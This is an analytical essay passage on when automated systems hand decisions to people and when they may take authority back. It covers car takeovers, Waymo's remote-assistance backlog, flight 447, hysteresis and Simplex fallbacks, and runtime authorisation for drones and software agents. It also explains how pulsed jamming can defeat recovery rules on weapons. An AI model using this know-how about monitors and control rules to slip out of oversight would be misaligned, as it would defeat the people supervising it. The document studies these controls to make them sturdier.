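At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes, or 524 metres altogether. The end of a motorway is on the map, and the regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough to stop before it gets there. The car cannot detect a lorry that has broken down round a bend that far ahead, so it has to brake by itself. The ten seconds therefore suit limits that the car can predict.

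The rule's main strength is that it defines what happens if the driver doesn't respond. The car can stop by itself, so the rule doesn't depend on the driver being informed or practised. Its weakness is that the car may stop in a motorway lane, where another vehicle can hit it. In an experiment that Wang and Zhou cite, drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, so some cars would begin to stop just before the driver responded. Flight 447's autopilot didn't give ten seconds' notice, and the aircraft had no equivalent of stopping in the lane.

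### A thousand requests at once

A car with a driver inside has somebody available, at least in principle. Driverless taxis share a small group of remote staff, which works well as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 cars, that each asks for help 0.2 times an hour and that each answer takes a minute. The average number of busy operators is

$$1{,}000\times0.2\times\frac{1}{60}\approx3.3$$

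With ten operators on duty, and requests that arrive independently, only about 1 request in 400 has to wait.

If something then affects every car, and each moving car sends six requests an hour, the company needs 100 operators to answer all 6,000 requests. Its ten operators can answer only 600 an hour, so the backlog grows at first by 5,400 an hour. Most of the fleet would stop within 15 minutes. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the backlog levels off when about 900 cars are stopped and 100 are moving, with each request taking an hour and a half to be answered.

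On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point, and that videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power failure. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car would sometimes ask a person to confirm its choice, and the power failure caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

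Independent reports confirm that the cars stopped, but the explanation comes from Waymo alone. The company hasn't published how many confirmation requests the cars made, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how many more staff would have been enough. The account is still believable, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. Waymo says it introduced the requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

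The arithmetic leaves out that some of the taxis were blocking others, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while another stationary car is in front of it. To clear the street, somebody has to see all the cars together and decide which should move first.

### Making the handback easier

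Liang and colleagues conclude that earlier warnings improve takeovers up to a point and then make them worse, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long this driver needs on this road and add a margin. That is difficult because measures of what the driver is thinking about are still experimental, although signals such as hands on the wheel are well tested.

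Predicting the need for a takeover isn't easy either. Wang and Zhou calculated how a typical driver would have braked in the preceding second, and found that people were more likely to take over if their car was closing in faster than it would have been with that braking. But adding this comparison to a prediction that already used speed and distance only raised the chance that it ranked a moment just before a takeover above an ordinary one from 75.6% to 76.5%.

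A partial handback reduces what the person has to take on. A car can return the steering to the driver and still be ready to brake in an emergency, and Wang and Zhou suggest that such systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up. On flight 447, software might have kept the wings level and held a safe pitch and thrust, neither of which requires an airspeed reading, while the pilots worked out what was wrong. It would have needed standard settings, like those in the written procedure, because the crew had just slowed down for turbulence and the engines were below the power needed for level flight. If the software had frozen the controls as they were, the aircraft would gradually have lost speed. This fallback is easy to propose in hindsight, and its designers would also have to show that it did no harm in other situations, such as after an engine failure.

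A remote operations centre that normally needs four operators can't keep 100 on duty in case of a power cut. It can call in extra people, but that may take an hour, and the cars in the example stop within 15 minutes. Answering many cars at once would be faster. An operator who sees 50 requests from the same district could tell every car there to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Because a wrong answer would affect every junction, the operator should spend more than the usual minute on it.

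Waymo's own remedy is to have its cars make fewer requests, by giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is wise depends on how often operators used to change the car's decision, which Waymo also hasn't published. If they confirmed it 999 times in 1,000, the requests probably did more harm by blocking streets than good by preventing mistakes. If they corrected one decision in 20, the cars may now make those mistakes with no operator to correct them.

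Other fallbacks don't need a person. A taxi that has waited a minute for an answer could pull over and park, which would have kept some of San Francisco's junctions clear. The time limit has to be short so that the car can find a space before it gets stuck in a queue, and the designers have to consider what happens when hundreds of cars look for a space at once.

Military operators will meet the same problem, since one jammer can affect every drone in an area. If eight reconnaissance drones each send the same officer a vehicle to judge at the same time, and she needs a minute for each, she can judge only three before the vehicles go out of view after three minutes. The fallback then determines what happens with the other five, even though the link works and an officer is on duty. She could get through all eight by giving each a few seconds, but she would be pressing the button by reflex.

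## When may the machine have its authority back?

After an officer has taken over a decision, the condition that fired the trigger may clear by itself. But a normal reading is weaker evidence after a trigger than before one. This is a reason not to return the machine's permission as soon as the measured quantity crosses back over its threshold, even though that would be the simplest design.

Suppose that an enemy jammer, when there is one, transmits for two seconds out of every three. On a quiet flight, the chance that one is at work might be 1 in 1,000, and a single clean position reading lowers it to about 1 in 3,000. Once a trigger has fired, the chance might be 50%. The imaginary reconnaissance drone is sure to get a clean reading if the jammer has gone, and has a one-in-three chance of getting one if it hasn't. After one clean reading, the chance that the jammer is still there is

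$$\frac{0.5\times\frac13}{0.5\times\frac13+0.5\times1}=0.25$$

The drone would therefore have a one-in-four chance of losing its position again within a second. That is why restoring a permission needs a separate decision, with stricter evidence than the drone needed to keep the permission.

### Separate thresholds

Using one threshold both to suspend and to restore authority also makes the system switch back and forth. Suppose the drone may nominate targets only while a reliability score is at least 0.7. Readings of 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 would change the permission every time, even though the drone's circumstances had hardly changed.

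Control engineers solve this with two thresholds. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small fluctuations around 20 don't switch it. The hysteresis band that Abraham and colleagues proposed for the river drones works the same way. If the reconnaissance drone lost its permission below 0.6 and regained it only above 0.8, none of the four readings would change its permission. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) describes a safety controller with two such thresholds and notes that the gap between them affects how often the system switches when it is pressed against a limit.

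One drawback is that the officer can no longer tell from a score of 0.7 whether the drone has its permission, because that depends on what happened earlier. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the same dependence on history in a scheme for software agents. Its experiments also showed that restriction and recovery can be tuned separately. Changing the threshold for restriction left recovery unchanged, while changing the settings for rebuilding trust made recovery faster or slower.

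Two thresholds help against noise but not against intermittent interference, which can make the score jump from 0.2 to 0.95 and back. Designers can add a waiting time. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) requires "risk OK for *T* seconds", rather than just "risk OK", before a robot's learned controller resumes. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, waiting also helps because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable by itself.

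A Simplex system can also require the machine to be well inside the safe set before the complex controller returns. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, a function *V(x)* measures how far the machine is from a stable resting state, and the fallback can recover from any state where *V(x)* is at most *c*. The complex controller gets control back only when

$$V(x)\le\alpha c,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

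With *c* = 10 and *α* = 0.5, for instance, the fallback keeps control until *V(x)* has fallen to 5.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) instead bases the decision on whether the machine is likely to stay safe for the next *m* control cycles. If the margin to the boundary is changing by 3 metres a second, each cycle lasts a tenth of a second and *m* is 20, the margin must be at least 6 metres. A stricter rule could guarantee that the fallback won't be needed during those cycles, but might keep the fallback in control longer than necessary.

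The same work treats its return rule as a rough guide, because safety doesn't depend on it. If the complex controller gets control back too early, the monitor takes it away again in time. That reasoning doesn't apply to a weapon when an enemy has been deceiving its sensors. The monitor may not detect the next deception, and nobody can undo a strike the weapon makes during one second of wrongly restored authority.

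### Oktenli's proposal

In August 2026, Burak Oktenli, the independent researcher who also answered the objection about protected zones, set out a recovery rule for weapons in an article for the Modern War Institute. His principle is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." It has four parts:

1. For every action, designers list the evidence that must currently hold. Nominating a target might require a healthy camera, a reliable position, a recent identification and an operator who can respond. Lawyers and commanders review the list before anyone uses the weapon.
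2. If a mandatory item fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. It regains the permission only on valid evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these.
3. The restored permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the position estimate or the version of the vision model changes before the weapon acts, the old authorisation no longer counts.
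4. Testers attack the restoration point itself. They plot the weapon's permissions during an attack and check whether pulsed interference makes them switch on and off, or whether old evidence survives a software change.

Oktenli doesn't give a waiting time or threshold because he thinks these should vary with the weapon and mission. He argues that his proposal fits Directive 3000.09, and that Manual 5000.101 already calls for tests under electronic attack but doesn't make permissions over time a standard measurement.

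The second part doesn't specify how much evidence the monitor needs before it treats an item as failed. If one bad reading is enough, the drone loses the benefit of a persistence time and will have many more false triggers, each followed by a slow recovery. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a design for software agents, is more precise. It allows hysteresis to slow recovery but not to delay a required response once the system has confirmed a critical failure, and it asks designers to treat ambiguous behaviour differently.

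The third part can't be taken literally either. Oktenli says that a change in the sensor frame, among other things, should cancel an authorisation, but a camera that delivers 30 frames a second would then cancel it 30 times a second. A designer has to specify which changes matter. For example, the authorisation might survive new frames as long as the camera has tracked the same vehicle without a break, and lapse if the track jumps to another vehicle.

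*HALO* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, shows how the third part could work in a program. When it blocks an action, it records the reason, the evidence that needs refreshing and which action a replacement may stand in for. The blocked action never regains its old authority. A replacement has to pass every check again with current evidence, and then receives a single-use token. If the agent was blocked from booking a flight, the recovery can lead to a new booking but can't authorise anything else.

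### Has anyone tested it?

Oktenli's article argues for the proposal but reports no tests of it. His earlier designs, which use some of the same ideas, have been tested only in simulation. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot with four levels of autonomy. The robot moves down a level when the trust score for its sensors falls below 0.6, and moves up only when the score exceeds 0.8 and it has spent a minimum time at the lower level. It may change level at most twice in ten seconds. The March report covers 350 simulated runs with seven kinds of fault and leaves physical experiments to a later version.

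*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an undated research abstract by Oktenli, reports an unsafe-action rate of 3.4% for his system in those simulations, compared with 42.3% for a single threshold and 18.7% for a Simplex switch. For the 75 physical runs he proposes, he counts an action as unsafe if it exceeds the speed or turning limit of the robot's current level. If the simulations used the same definition, the figures measure how well each system kept to those limits, not how often the robot hit something. They also cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the recovery rule contributed.

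*Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), also by Oktenli, is more relevant here because it deals only with recovery. It combines five kinds of evidence into a score, including the trend in sensor trust, confirmation by an operator and the time since the lockout began. The score determines how far the machine may return towards normal operation. Oktenli ran more than 27,000 randomised trials of the software, but lists hardware-in-the-loop testing as one of the remaining gaps. Random trials are also a poor test of how the software would handle an enemy who is deliberately looking for a pattern that defeats it.

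### Two seconds on, one second off

Suppose a jammer repeatedly transmits for two seconds and pauses for one. If the drone regains its permission on the first clean sample, it does so 20 times a minute and holds the permission for up to a third of the time. Requiring ten clean seconds would keep the permission suspended for as long as this pattern continues.

In general, if each burst lasts *b* seconds, each pause lasts *g* and the drone needs *T* clean seconds, the share of time with the permission is

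$$\frac{\max(0,\;g-T)}{b+g}$$

An enemy who wants the drone to act at a chosen moment can still manage it by pausing for 11 seconds instead of one. The drone then has permission to act for one second in every 13. The ten-second rule slows the enemy down and gives the officer more time to notice.

The longer wait delays recovery by ten seconds after every harmless dropout. On the radio link with bursts of losses described earlier, a trigger that fired after three missed heartbeats went off 53 times an hour. At that rate, the delays would leave the machine without the permission for nearly nine more minutes an hour, or longer if further losses restarted the count.

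The other drawback is that the enemy can keep the permission switched off with very little effort. One pulse of a tenth of a second every ten seconds is enough, because the drone never gets ten clean seconds in a row. Under the rule that accepts the first clean sample, the enemy would have to jam continuously to do the same. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference could be used to restore permissions too early, but a strict waiting time also makes such interference more effective at denying them.

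A compromise is to require at least 90% of the last 20 seconds, and the current sample, to be clean. The table compares the three rules for a drone with no interference beforehand.

| Rule | Two seconds on, one off | A tenth of a second every ten seconds | Extra delay after one two-second dropout |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First clean sample | Permission for up to 33% of the time | Permission for up to 99% of the time | None |
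| Ten clean seconds | Never restored | Never restored | 10 s |
| 90% of the last 20 seconds | Restored once, for a second | Permission for up to 99% of the time | None |

The third rule looks best in the table, but it still restores permission on the first clean sample after a short interruption. That seems acceptable for following a vehicle but too weak for attacking one.

None of the three rules helps against a lasting false signal. An enemy can satisfy all three by feeding the drone a steady false position for 20 seconds, so Oktenli also lists independent confirmation and operator input.

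### Manual resets and autopilots

Many industrial safety systems don't restart by themselves. Releasing the emergency stop on a factory machine normally only makes a restart possible, and someone has to press a separate control to start it. A tripped household circuit breaker stays off until someone switches it back on. A manual reset brings a person to the machine, and that person may see a danger that no sensor covers, such as a hand in the press.

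A person can reset a system without finding out why it stopped, as the engineers at the Saudi refinery did in June 2017. A manual reset is more useful if the person has to record what failed and what has changed since.

On the Airbus A330 and A340, the crew could regain use of the autopilot while the airspeed readings were still wrong. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017), when all the airspeed readings differ significantly, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the flight director bars, which show the pilot how to steer, disappear from the display. Analysis showed that if two readings became similar again while both were still wrong, the computers would restore the bars and let the crew re-engage the autopilot, which might then pitch the aircraft abruptly.

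The rule took agreement between two sensors as proof that they had recovered. But two iced-up probes can agree because they have the same fault, so a recovery rule needs independent confirmation. In 2010, EASA required a change to the flight manual so that crews would follow the right procedure. Airbus later developed software that blocks the autopilot while the airspeed is unreliable, and EASA made the upgrade compulsory.

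On Air France flight 447, the flight director bars disappeared and came back several times, sometimes in a different mode, while the pilots were struggling to control the aircraft. In a passage that pilots quote in the forum discussion *AF 447 Thread No. 12*, the French investigators suggested requiring the crew to switch the bars back on, as it does the autopilot. This would prompt the crew to check that the commands made sense. The investigators asked EASA to review when crews should have to do this.

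### When nobody can be reached

A weapon that has lost its link to an operator can't be manually reset, because no person is connected to it. There may also be too few people to handle every restoration. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that Ukrainian frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength.

If the machine can't reach anyone, the decision to restore its authority has to come from the commander who approved the recovery rule before launch. Dai and colleagues would let autonomy expand only if each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person to report problems to. When a drone is out of contact, that person can't apply the rule but can still be held responsible for it.

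Whether the rule may let a machine resume a function by itself depends on which evidence failed. The reconnaissance drone can reasonably resume its route by itself once its camera has matched the ground to its map for long enough, because an officer can correct a wrong turn later. It has to wait for the link to return before it may nominate targets again, because no onboard sensor can replace the officer who corrects the list.

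Permission to attack is harder because waiting can also cost lives. Let *ε* be the chance that the evidence is still false, *W* the harm of acting on false evidence and *D* the harm of withholding a permission that would have been sound. Restoring the permission does less expected harm when *εW* is smaller than (1 − *ε*)*D*, or

$$\varepsilon<\frac{D}{D+W}$$

Suppose an interceptor protects a ship from missiles over an empty sea. If it stays suspended, the ship may be lost, so *D* is 100. A wrong shot wastes an interceptor, so *W* is 1. Restoring the permission is better unless the evidence is more than 99% likely to be false. For a weapon searching for a vehicle in a town, *D* might be 5 for a missed chance and *W* 100 for a wrong attack, which lowers the limit to below 5%. The single clean reading in the first example left a 25% chance that the jammer was still there, so on that evidence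 the interceptor should resume and the weapon in the town should not.

Ten seconds is also a long time for the interceptor, because a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in that time. A short delay and confirmation by a second type of sensor, such as an infrared camera alongside the radar, would suit it better. The interceptor also needs tight limits on what it may shoot at. If the ship is under an airline route, a wrong shot could kill hundreds of people. With *W* at 1,000, the limit drops to about 9%, and the interceptor should wait too.

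*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal for US law by the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar distinction. It would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but would exempt time-critical defence and let operational commanders waive the rule. The proposal covers the decision to attack, not whether to give a permission back to the machine. Five seconds would be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but probably not to work out whether a jammer has really gone.

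The legal presumption of civilian status also applies in the case of the weapon in the town, regardless of how the harms compare. The safest rule is to restore its permission to attack only after a person has looked at the target again. If the link doesn't come back before the weapon runs low on fuel, it has to end its mission without attacking.
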